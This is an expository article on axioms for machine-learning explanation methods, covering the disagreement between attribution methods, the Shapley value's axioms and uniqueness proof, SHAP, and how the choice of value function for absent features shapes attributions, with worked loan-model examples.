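# Axioms for explanation in machine learning: what they have achieved and where they fail

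## Why researchers turned to axioms

An axiom for explanation in machine learning is a property, stated in advance, that every acceptable method of explaining a model must have. A typical axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the model's output. The approach comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing a group's winnings among its members satisfies four such properties. Researchers have since used axioms to judge numerical scores for a model's inputs, logical reasons for its predictions and, in work on causal abstraction, claims about the algorithm a neural network runs internally.

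### A model, a prediction and an attribution

A model here is a function f that takes a list of numbers, called its features, and returns one number, called its prediction. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built such a model from a public dataset of 32,581 consumer loan applications. Its features include the applicant's age, income and home ownership and the size and purpose of the loan. Its prediction is the probability that the applicant will default. One applicant in the paper is 34, rents, earns $92,000 a year and wants to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The model's prediction is 0.94.

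A feature attribution explains one prediction by giving each feature a number for its part in it. For this applicant, Pratama and Tseng report +0.33 for the loan amount, −0.07 for the venture purpose, −0.06 for income and −0.01 for age, after averaging the rescaled scores of two methods. A positive number means that the feature raised the predicted risk. Lenders can use such numbers to tell applicants why they were turned down, which applicants in most jurisdictions have a right to know. Nobody can read the reason directly from a model like this one, which combines four ensembles of decision trees with a neural network.

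When every feature adds its own separate amount to the output, an attribution method can simply report those amounts. Attribution is harder when features interact. For example, a $92,000 loan is riskier for someone who earns $92,000 a year than for someone who earns $1 million. The extra risk comes from the loan amount and the income together, and the model's arithmetic does not determine how to divide it between them, so different methods divide it differently.

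### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, named and measured disagreement between explanation methods. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies for half an hour each. Twenty-two almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. They were concerned when two methods picked out different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. Almost none minded differences in the raw numbers, since different methods use different scales. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial under one method and against it under another.

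The team turned these complaints into six measures. Suppose one method ranks an applicant's features, by size of score, as loan amount (+), income (−), purpose (−) and age (−), and another ranks them as loan amount (+), income (+), age (−) and purpose (−). The measures then have the following values.

| Measure | What it computes | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both lists contain | 4/4 |
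| Rank agreement | Share that both lists contain in the same position | 2/4 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both lists contain with the same sign | 3/4 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 1/4 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient over a chosen set of features | 0.80 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order | 5/6 |

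So the same two explanations can agree perfectly or hardly at all, depending on what the reader wanted from them.

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six methods. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, fits a simple linear formula to the results and uses its coefficients as the scores. KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley value, treating the features as the group's members and the prediction as the winnings. The other four methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly. They are the plain gradient, Gradient × Input (the gradient times the feature's value), SmoothGrad (the average gradient over noisy copies of the input) and Integrated Gradients (which accumulates gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one). The data were records of criminal defendants, German loan applications, news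 sentences and photographs, and the six models ranged from logistic regression to an image network.

Agreement between the methods varied widely. For a neural network that classified 4,937 defendants as high or low risk from seven features, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for at least some defendants. On news text, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole segments of the image, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the team ran the methods that depend on random samples until further samples made little difference, or used far more samples than earlier work recommended.

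In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners, about half of whom had also been interviewed, looked at pairs of explanations that the team had picked for their high disagreement and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient × Input in 7%. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and about as many were that an explanation matched the participant's intuition. One participant preferred Integrated Gradients to SmoothGrad, calling it more rigorous "based on the paper and axioms".

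Fourteen participants said that they encountered such conflicts in their daily work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two proposed some measure of fidelity to the model. The paper's often-repeated figure of 86% who use ad hoc heuristics or feel unsure is therefore based on twelve people, all from groups with an interest in explainability. This is weak evidence about the profession as a whole, though it fits the measurements, since people who have no standard for choosing will choose by habit.

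More recent measurements also show explanation methods disagreeing. In their loan data, Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP (the family of Shapley-based methods to which KernelSHAP belongs) and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but ordered those eight quite differently, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.43. LIME's top feature, outright home ownership, came eleventh under SHAP. These rankings average over 100 applicants for SHAP and 50 for LIME, so some of the gap may come from the samples. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports that on the German loan data LIME shared only six of its top ten features with the SHAP methods, which all picked the same ten. The SHAP methods all estimate the same quantity, so their agreement does not confirm that choice. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out, in connection with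 flood detection from radar images, that even a single method can give different attributions for the same prediction when its settings change, and that the choice of reference input matters especially.

### Nothing to check the answer against

It is hard to settle this disagreement with another measurement, as scientists in most fields would try to do when two instruments disagree. Anyone with access to the loan model can already find out exactly what it returns for any applicant, real or imaginary. The disagreement is over how to compress all those outputs into one number per feature, and running the model again does not show which compression is correct.

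Researchers have still tried to test attributions, usually by deleting the features with the highest scores and measuring how far the prediction moves. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that classifies the methods by their mathematical assumptions, describes several problems with these tests. Deletion produces inputs unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may move because the input is strange rather than because the feature mattered. Retraining the model without the feature avoids this but requires a full training run for every test. Different tests also conflict, and a method that ranks first on one can rank last on another. Researchers can check a method against a known answer by planting a giveaway word in the training text, confirming that the model relies on it, and seeing whether the method ranks that word near the top. They can't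 do this for a bank's model, because it contains no planted answer.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) describes axioms as a way around this obstacle. Even if nobody can check the scores, researchers can ask what properties any sensible scores would have and work out which methods produce scores that have them.

### What a proof can deliver

For example, the dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that never changes the output. Completeness requires the scores to sum to the model's prediction for the applicant minus its prediction for a baseline, the reference input that the method compares the applicant with.

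Suppose a model uses only income and returns 0.30 for the applicant and 0.20 for the baseline. The dummy axiom gives every other feature a score of zero. Completeness requires the scores to sum to 0.10, so income must get +0.10. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that whenever a model depends on a single feature j, that feature must receive f(xⱼ) − f(x′ⱼ), where x is the applicant and x′ the baseline, and the rest must receive zero. This is a small uniqueness theorem, a proof that exactly one method satisfies a given list of axioms. The theorems behind the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients establish uniqueness for models whose features interact, which requires more axioms.

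If the baseline is dropped and the scores must sum to the prediction itself, no method can satisfy the axioms for every model. For example, if a model returns 0.20 for everybody, no feature ever changes its output. The dummy axiom therefore sets every score to zero, and the scores cannot sum to 0.20. This is a small impossibility theorem. Larger ones concern properties that people actually want together. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), for instance, when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stay stable when the model is retrained and also place every feature in order.

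Often a proof shows only that a particular method breaks a particular axiom, which takes just one counterexample. Suppose a model multiplies two features, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, both features equal 1, and the baseline is (0, 0). The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The gradient at (1, 1) is 1 for each feature, so Gradient × Input gives each a score of 1. The scores sum to 2 instead of 1, so the method breaks completeness, and anyone who requires completeness can rule it out without running an experiment.

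### The case for axioms, and how to judge it

Sarpong and Commey offer three arguments for using axioms. First, a statement such as "Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness" is a theorem, so it holds for any dataset. Second, axioms reveal when two methods that look different compute the same thing. Third, and most important for the disagreement problem, they argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers, so stating the axioms "converts an unresolvable empirical dispute into a modeling decision".

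Their example uses the same product x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Against the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. Against the baseline (1, 0), only x₂ has changed, so it gets the whole 1 and x₁ gets 0. Both answers are correct, because each describes a different comparison. Sarpong and Commey generalise that when two methods differ in their baseline or in another such choice, their disagreement comes from that choice and is not evidence about the model.

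This is a good argument for stating one's assumptions, but a weaker one for thinking that axioms end disputes, because somebody still has to make the modelling decision, and the lender and the applicant may want different ones. People may also dispute the axioms themselves. Taimeskhanov and Garreau think the usual ones are too restrictive. They prove that any method satisfying completeness, the dummy axiom, linearity (the attributions of a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their attributions) and a continuity condition must stay close to a version of Gradient × Input whenever the model is nearly linear. They suspect that such a method would inherit the known faults of Gradient × Input. They prefer to keep only linearity, fix the attributions of very simple models, and build the attributions of more complex models from those. But different starting attributions lead to different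 existing methods, so somebody still has to choose where to start.

Axioms settle a dispute if the parties accept them and only one answer satisfies them. Otherwise, the dispute can become one about which axioms to accept, or about how to choose some input that the axioms do not govern.

The income-only model shows how easily a dispute can move to the choice of baseline. The two axioms left exactly one answer, +0.10, but only for a baseline whose prediction was 0.20. Suppose the lender used the average applicant as that baseline, but the applicant would rather compare herself with the riskiest person the lender accepted, for whom the model returns 0.35. Her income then scores −0.05. Both parties accept both axioms and apply them correctly, but they still disagree about whether her income counted against her.

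*GRANITE* (2026), which describes a method for finding regions of the data where explanations agree, defines the problem in a way that relocates the dispute in this way. Under its definition, two explanations of the same type disagree only when they differ because of how they fill in features treated as absent or how they count the joint effects of several features. A dispute can also move to the axioms themselves. For example, an auditor may want a ranking faithful to the model now in use, while a regulator wants one that remains stable when the model is retrained. The impossibility result for correlated features means that they cannot both have a full ranking, but it does not determine which of them should give way.

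## The Shapley value and its four axioms

Lloyd Shapley proved his theorem about dividing a group's winnings while he was a doctoral student at Princeton. Decades later, machine learning researchers borrowed the formula and the proof. The proof is short enough to follow on a two-player game, and it shows how much of the result depends on each axiom.

### Cooperative games and marginal contributions

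A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number v(S) to every group S of players, called a coalition, with v(∅) = 0 for the empty coalition. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, interprets v(S) as the amount the members of S can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. One number per coalition is enough only if the players measure their winnings on a common scale and can transfer them freely to one another, as with money.

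Suppose player 1 can earn 2 alone, player 2 can earn 4 alone, and the two can earn 10 together:

v(∅) = 0, v(1) = 2, v(2) = 4, v(12) = 10

Working together brings in 4 more than the players could earn separately, and they have to agree on how to divide it.

A player's marginal contribution to a coalition S is the amount by which the winnings rise when the player joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Player 1 contributes 2 to the empty coalition but 10 − 4 = 6 to a coalition that already contains player 2. If the players arrived one at a time and each took their marginal contribution, their shares would add up to exactly 10 but would depend on who came first. The lecture notes *The Shapley value* illustrate the unfairness with buyers who form a group to get a bulk discount. The first buyers may pay a large set-up cost, while later ones join a group already big enough to get the discount. Shapley averages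 each player's marginal contribution over every possible order of arrival.

| Order of arrival | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 2, then 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 6 |

The Shapley value of this game is therefore 4 for player 1 and 6 for player 2. In general, if π stands for an order of the n players and P(π, i) for the set of players who come before i in that order, the random-order form of the Shapley value is

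φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_π [v(P(π, i) ∪ {i}) − v(P(π, i))]

There are n! orders, but many of them repeat the same calculation, because a marginal contribution depends on who has already arrived and not on the sequence in which they came. If the members of S come before i, they can arrive in |S|! sequences, and the players after i can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences. Grouping the orders in this way gives the subset form, in which the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i:

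φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

With three players, the weights are 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining each of the other two players alone, and 1/3 for joining both. In an example from the lecture notes, nobody earns anything alone, players 1 and 2 earn 90 together, players 1 and 3 earn 80, players 2 and 3 earn 70, and all three earn 120. Player 1 gets 0/3 + 90/6 + 80/6 + 50/3 = 45, player 2 gets 40, and player 3 gets 35.

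The value depends on how easily others could replace a player. In one of Shapley's examples, each player owns a left or a right glove, and only a pair can be sold, for $1. With one left glove and two right gloves, a right-glove owner contributes something only by arriving after the left glove and before the other right glove, which happens in one order out of six. Each right-glove owner therefore gets 1/6 of a dollar, and the left-glove owner gets 2/3.

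### The axioms

The four axioms for a game are as follows.

- Completeness: the players' shares sum to v(N), the winnings of the full group.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if the same players play two games, v and w, each player's share of the combined game v + w is the sum of their shares of v and of w.

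Some authors count three axioms instead of four, but the theorem is the same. According to Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, Shapley proposed three, one of which combined completeness with the dummy axiom. The combined axiom requires any group that includes every influential player to divide all the winnings among its members, leaving nothing for anyone else. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, also list three, because they treat completeness as part of what it means to divide the winnings.

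The Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. In any order of arrival, the players' marginal contributions add up to v(N), since v(∅) = 0, so their averages also add up to v(N). A dummy player contributes zero in every order, so its average is zero. Swapping two interchangeable players in every order gives the same set of orders, so their averages are equal. The formula is a weighted sum of the numbers v(S), with fixed weights, so applying it to v + w gives the sum of the results for v and w.

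### Why no other division satisfies them

The harder half of the theorem is that no other value satisfies the axioms. The proof breaks the game into unanimity games, which are so simple that the axioms allow only one way to divide each of them. For a coalition T, the unanimity game u_T assigns 1 to any coalition that contains every member of T and 0 to all others.

The two-player game splits into three of these:

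v = 2u₁ + 4u₂ + 4u₁₂

Player 1 alone triggers only the first piece and earns 2, player 2 alone triggers only the second and earns 4, and together they trigger all three and earn 10. Each piece has only one permissible division:

1. In 2u₁, player 2 never adds anything and gets 0 by the dummy axiom. By completeness, player 1 gets the whole 2.
2. In 4u₂, player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 4, for the same reasons.
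3. In 4u₁₂, neither player earns anything without the other. They are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by completeness those shares are 2 and 2.

Additivity then requires each player's share of v to be the sum of their shares of the pieces. Player 1 gets 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 and player 2 gets 0 + 4 + 2 = 6, as in the table.

Every game has exactly one such split. The coefficient of a single player's unanimity game is what that player earns alone. The coefficient for a larger coalition T is v(T) minus the coefficients of all the smaller coalitions inside T, so working upwards from single players fixes every coefficient. Coefficients can be negative. In the three-player example, the pairs have coefficients of 90, 80 and 70, which sum to 240, but the full group earns only 120, so its coefficient is −120. Player 1 gets half of 90, half of 80 and a third of −120, which is again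 45.

This gives a third way of writing the Shapley value. Each coefficient measures what a group produces jointly beyond what its smaller subgroups produce, and the Shapley value divides that amount equally among the group's members. In the loan example, the extra risk from the applicant's loan amount and income together is one such amount, and anyone who accepts the four axioms must split it equally between the two.

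Completeness, symmetry and the dummy axiom alone determine the division in each unanimity game, and additivity extends the result to all other games. According to the lecture notes, all of the axioms are needed, because dropping any one of symmetry, dummy and additivity allows several different divisions.

### Monotonicity instead of additivity

Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, derived the same formula without the additivity or dummy axioms. He replaced them with monotonicity, which requires that if a game changes so that a player's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, that player's share does not fall. The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies completeness, symmetry and monotonicity.

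In the two-player game v, for example, player 1 adds 2 when joining the empty coalition and 6 when joining player 2. Let w be another game with w(1) = 2, w(2) = 2 and w(12) = 8. The players in w are interchangeable, so by symmetry and completeness each gets 4. Player 1 again adds 2 to the empty coalition and 8 − 2 = 6 when joining player 2. Since these contributions are the same in both games, monotonicity implies that player 1's share cannot be lower in either game than in the other. Player 1 therefore also gets 4 in v, and completeness gives player 2 the remaining 6. For larger games, the proof in Young's *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982) starts from a symmetric game and brings in one unanimity game at a time.

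The proof needs just one consequence of monotonicity, that a player's share depends only on the player's own marginal contributions. Young considers this only slightly stronger than the dummy axiom, and much weaker than the dummy axiom and linearity together. Additivity then follows, so someone who objects to it but accepts completeness and symmetry must also reject monotonicity, which many people will find harder to do.

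### From players to features

Statisticians used the Shapley value to explain models well before the current interest in explainable AI. Kumar and colleagues cite proposals from 1987 and 2001 for dividing a linear regression's R², the share of variance it explains, among its predictors. Later methods applied the Shapley value to single predictions, taking v(S) to be the model's output when only the features in S are present. The output with no features present, which is usually not zero, is the baseline prediction.

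Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, announced that a single representation covered several existing explanation methods and was the only one with certain important properties. The full version, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), named the result SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. It treats an explanation as a small model in its own right:

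g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M

Each zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φᵢ is the feature's attribution, and φ₀ is the output with no features present. Lundberg and Lee showed that six methods all produce explanations of this form:

- LIME fits such a formula directly, by regression.
- DeepLIFT passes the difference between a neural network's output and its output on a reference input back through the layers to the features.
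- Layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation set to zero.
- Shapley regression values come from retraining the model on every subset of the features.
- Shapley sampling values avoid the retraining by averaging over values from the training data, and use only a sample of the subsets.
- Quantitative Input Influence includes a nearly identical sampling method, which its developers arrived at independently.

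They then listed three properties: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is the same as completeness. Missingness means that a feature gets zero attribution if it is absent from the explained input, such as a word that does not occur in the text. Consistency is Young's monotonicity applied to models. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, that feature's attribution must not fall. Their theorem is that only the Shapley value has this form and all three properties, although they wrongly treated symmetry as redundant.

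Lundberg and Lee used the theorem to choose between methods. LIME and DeepLIFT produce explanations of the form the theorem covers but do not in general return Shapley values, so each must break at least one of the properties. DeepLIFT satisfies local accuracy and missingness, so it must break consistency. LIME breaks local accuracy, consistency or both, because its developers chose the weights in its regression by rule of thumb.

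The theorem also led to a practical method. An exact calculation needs v(S) for all 2^M subsets of M features, which is 128 subsets for seven features and more than a billion for thirty. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression returns exact Shapley values if it has no penalty for complexity and weights each coalition of size s by

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, a coalition of one or three features gets a weight of 1/4 and a coalition of two gets 1/8. The empty and full coalitions get infinite weight, which forces the formula to fit them exactly. In the two-player game, this means that φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 10. The two remaining coalitions have equal weights, so the regression minimises (2 − φ₁)² + (4 − φ₂)², and the solution is again φ₁ = 4 and φ₂ = 6.

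KernelSHAP runs this regression on a sample of coalitions. In tests on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used three out of a hundred, it needed fewer runs of the model than Shapley sampling to produce accurate estimates. LIME's scores sometimes converged to numbers clearly different from the Shapley values.

Lundberg and Lee also asked people recruited online to divide credit in two stories. In the first, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, and 2 for a patient with both. In the second, three men earned $5 because the best answered five questions correctly, while the others answered four and none. The Shapley value gives the two symptoms 1 each. It gives the men $3, $2 and $0, because either of the first two could have earned the first $4 and only the first could have earned the last dollar. People's answers matched SHAP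 much better than the other methods. The comparison used only the most common answer among 30 people for the first story and 52 for the second. Any method that satisfies completeness and symmetry would also give the symptoms 1 each. The second story is about sharing money, so it may show that people find Shapley's division fair without showing that it helps them understand a model.

### Does additivity make sense for explanations?

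Additivity has a clear justification in some games. Narahari's example is a cricket match in which winning the toss matters. Before the toss, a player faces a weighted mixture of two games, one for each result, and the player's expected payoff should be the same weighted mixture of the payoffs in those games. The lecture notes also consider two shared services, where each user's share of the combined bill should be the sum of their shares of the separate bills. The justification is weaker in other games, since playing two games together may lead people to behave in ways that neither game would on its own. Kumar and colleagues quote Osborne and Rubinstein's standard textbook, which calls the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

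Additivity is clearly useful when a model's prediction is itself a sum. If a lender's model adds the outputs of several smaller models, each feature's attribution for the whole should be the sum of its attributions for the parts. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) argue more generally in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that, because an attribution forces the model into a linear form with one number per feature, it should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has.

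Kumar and colleagues describe a rival rule that satisfies completeness, symmetry and the dummy axiom, but not additivity. It gives zero to every dummy feature and divides the total equally among the rest. Suppose a linear model predicts an applicant's risk from two features. Compared with an average applicant, the loan amount raises the predicted risk by 0.30 and age lowers it by 0.01. The Shapley values are +0.30 and −0.01. The rival rule divides the total of 0.29 equally and gives each feature +0.145, so age appears to have raised the risk even though it lowered it. Kumar and colleagues, who criticize Shapley-based explanations, accept that additivity seems necessary for attributions to mean anything in an additive model.

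The rival rule also breaks monotonicity, because it gives player 1 a share of 5 in the game v and 4 in the game w, although player 1 makes the same contributions in both. By Young's theorem, every alternative to the Shapley value that keeps completeness and symmetry violates monotonicity in some game. This is probably the best defence of additivity, but it may not persuade someone who cares about only one model. Additivity and monotonicity both restrict how the explanations of different models relate, and an applicant refused a loan has no particular reason to care how the lender would have explained another model.

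Kumar and colleagues object mainly to how the Shapley value treats models that are not additive. Suppose a model multiplies its d features, which are independent and each average zero. Let v(S) be the average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the others vary. If even one feature varies, the average output is zero. Only the full set of features can have a nonzero v(S), so every feature gets f(x)/d, whatever its own value. With two features at x = (10, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5.

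Equal shares are a strange answer for someone who wants to know which change would move the prediction most. Raising the second feature by 0.1 doubles the output to 2, while raising the first by 0.1 increases it only to 1.01. Kumar and colleagues conclude that, for this purpose, Shapley values are as uninformative about non-additive models as the rival rule is about linear ones. The assumption of zero averages is plausible, since analysts often subtract the average from each feature before training. Equal shares still have some justification, because replacing either feature with its average would reduce the output to zero.

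However, symmetry and completeness are enough to force equal shares here, without additivity, because the game is a single unanimity game multiplied by f(x). The rival rule also gives 0.5 and 0.5. The difference between 10 and 0.1 was already lost when v assigned zero to each feature on its own.

The difference returns if both features average 1 instead of 0. The average output is then 1, the same as the prediction, so the attributions must sum to zero. The first feature on its own takes the expected output from 1 to 10, and the second takes it from 1 to 0.1. The Shapley value gives them +4.95 and −4.95, which correctly describes a high value and a low value cancelling out. The rival rule gives both features zero, so additivity makes the explanation more informative in this case. The equal shares in the original example came from the definition of v(S), which the four axioms take as given.

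## What it means for a feature to be absent

In a coalitional game, any group of players can play without the others and win some amount, but a machine learning model can't run on part of an input. A lender's model that takes an age, an income and a loan amount can't return anything from the age and income alone. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) write in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that machine learning models "are not coalitional games by default". Anyone who wants Shapley values for a prediction must first turn the model into a game by choosing a value function v(S), where S is a set of features. The features in S keep their values from the explained input, so choosing v means choosing what replaces the other features.

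### Three value functions

Let x be the input being explained, x_S its values for the features in S, and R the remaining features. Most researchers use one of three value functions.

- Single baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R). The remaining features take their values from one baseline input x′.
- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]. The remaining features take their values from random members of the population, whatever x_S is, and v(S) is the average prediction. Some authors call this version marginal.
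- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The average covers only those members of the population who match the explained input on every feature in S. Some authors call this version observational.

Suppose S contains only income, and the applicant earns $92,000. The single-baseline version combines her income with the baseline applicant's age and loan amount. The interventional version combines it with the age and loan amount of each randomly chosen applicant in turn. The conditional version uses only applicants who earn $92,000, who may well be older than average and want larger loans.

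The interventional attributions are the average of the single-baseline attributions over baselines drawn from the population. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that they equal the conditional attributions when the features are independent of one another, but in most real datasets the features are dependent.

A single baseline is the simplest option, but it can be arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe a linear model with height, weight and gender as its features, and use zero as the baseline for each. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1, although the model makes the same predictions. Using the average person as the baseline removes this problem, but that person is half male and half female. Being free to choose the baseline can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving a rejected applicant a baseline that shares her age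 and anything else she can't change, so that only features within her control get credit. Integrated Gradients also requires choosing a baseline.

### The axioms govern the game, not the model

The choice of value function can determine whether a feature that the model ignores gets credit. In Sundararajan and Najmi's example, the model takes two features, x and y, and returns y². Nearly half the population has (x, y) = (1, 1), nearly half has (1, 2), and a tiny fraction has (5, 5), so the average prediction is about 2.5. The input to explain is (5, 5), for which the model returns 25.

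| Value function | v(∅) | v(x) | v(y) | v(xy) | x gets | y gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 24 |
| Single baseline (1, 2) | 4 | 4 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 21 |
| Interventional | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Conditional | 2.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 11.25 | 11.25 |

In the conditional row, x gets the same attribution as y. Everyone with x = 5 also has y = 5, so knowing x is enough to predict an output of 25. Whichever feature is added first contributes the full 22.5 and the other contributes nothing, so each averages 11.25.

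This does not contradict Shapley's theorem, which concerns the game v. In the conditional game, x is not a dummy player because it adds 22.5 to the empty coalition. It is a dummy feature only of the model f. All four axioms hold for v under every value function, but people who cite the dummy axiom to support an explanation usually mean that it holds for f. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2026 paper on fairness audits, notes that the axiom holds for f in the interventional version but not in the conditional one.

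A feature's conditional attribution can also fall when raising the feature raises the prediction. Suppose a model returns 100x + y, and the population is split equally among people with (x, y) = (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If x stays at 1, raising y from 0 to 1 raises the prediction from 100 to 101, but the conditional attribution of y falls from +16.1 to −7.9. This happens because everyone with y = 0 has x = 1, so a low y is evidence of a high prediction.

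Sundararajan and Najmi also report that conditional attributions break linearity, but this depends on which features count as players. For the model y², they treat y as the only feature and give it the full 22.5. For a second model that returns x, they give y nothing. For the sum of the two models, with both features as players, y gets 13.25 instead of 22.5. If both features are players in all three models, y gets 11.25 for the first and 2 for the second, which add up to 13.25. The failure still matters for tree ensembles, because an analyst might naturally explain each tree using only the features it splits on.

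Another complaint, which also applies to the interventional version, is that features the model treats alike can get different attributions. Suppose a model returns x + y, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. If x equals 2 with probability p and y equals 2 with probability q, then at (2, 2) x gets 1 − p and y gets 1 − q, which differ unless p = q. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) reply in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that this is sensible, because the value further from its average explains more of the prediction's departure from the average prediction.

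Sundararajan and Najmi respond to these problems with a uniqueness theorem whose axioms concern f. They treat completeness as part of the problem's definition and require linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and two further properties. The first is that changing a feature's units, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change its attribution. The second is that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must never lower its attribution. Under some technical conditions, only the single-baseline Shapley value satisfies all of these. But the theorem assumes the baseline has already been chosen, so it supports an attribution of 24 for y against one baseline and 21 against the other.

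### Adding a copy of a feature

The axioms also do not specify the list of players. Suppose again that a model multiplies independent features, each averaging zero. If the model has two features, A and B, and both equal 1 in the explained input, each gets an attribution of 1/2.

Now add a feature C that is always a copy of B. Under the conditional value function, knowing C is as good as knowing B, so v(AB) = v(AC) = v(ABC) = 1 and every other coalition yields 0. A adds 1 unless it arrives before both B and C, so it gets 2/3. B adds 1 only if it arrives after A and before C, which happens in one of the six orders, so it gets 1/6, as does C. Everybody's prediction is the same as before, but A's share has risen, and B and C together get 1/3, down from the 1/2 that B got alone.

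Kumar and colleagues, who identified this problem, point out that it affects fairness audits. If B is a sensitive feature and C is an innocuous one that matches it perfectly, an auditor who lists both will report a different influence for B than an auditor who lists only B.

The interventional version avoids this problem when the model never uses C, but it has a different problem when the model might use either copy. Because B and C are always equal, the three formulas below return the same prediction for every real person, yet their interventional attributions differ.

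| Formula | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A × B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A × (B + C)/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A × (2B − C) | 1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |

The conditional attributions are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 for all three formulas. The better behaviour depends on whether the explanation should describe the formula or its predictions for real people.

### Should a proxy get credit?

Critics of conditional averages assume that a feature the model doesn't use should get no credit. Kumar and colleagues describe two camps, one that finds credit for unused features paradoxical and one that thinks a feature has influence if it can be inferred from the features the model does use. The classic reason for the second view is redlining, in which lenders discriminate through a proxy such as neighbourhood.

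Suppose a lender's model uses postcode but not ethnicity as an input, and the two are closely correlated. The interventional attribution of ethnicity is zero, however much the model disadvantages one group. The conditional attribution is nonzero, so it can alert an auditor to a possible problem. But if the legal rule only prohibits using ethnicity as an input, the auditor could wrongly conclude from this attribution that the lender has broken it.

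In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used health data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). BMI received zero interventional attributions but nonzero conditional ones, and including it among the features being scored lowered the scores of the features that the model did use. They suggest using conditional attributions to detect hidden bias, but acknowledge that ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies. A conditional score alone is weak evidence of discrimination, because any feature correlated with the prediction can receive one, whatever the reason for the correlation.

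### Inputs that never occur

Critics of interventional averages think an explanation should depend only on how the model treats inputs that could occur. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with three features, where the third is always the product of the first two. To calculate v for the first two features alone, the interventional method keeps their values and draws the third at random. In nearly every resulting input, the third feature is not the product of the other two. The training data contained no such inputs, so the model's outputs on them are weak evidence of what it learned. Similarly, in the copied-feature example, the three formulas got different scores only because the method used inputs in which B and C differed. A developer can exploit this by making a model behave well on the artificial inputs and badly on real ones.

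Conditional averages avoid impossible inputs in principle, but they are hard to estimate. With d features there are 2^d coalitions, each of which may need its own conditional distribution. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a person who is 5.879 feet tall. Few other people in a dataset, if any, will have exactly that height. If every value in the explained input is unique, any one feature identifies the person, so the first feature added gets all the credit. Averaging over every order in which the features could be added then gives each an equal share.

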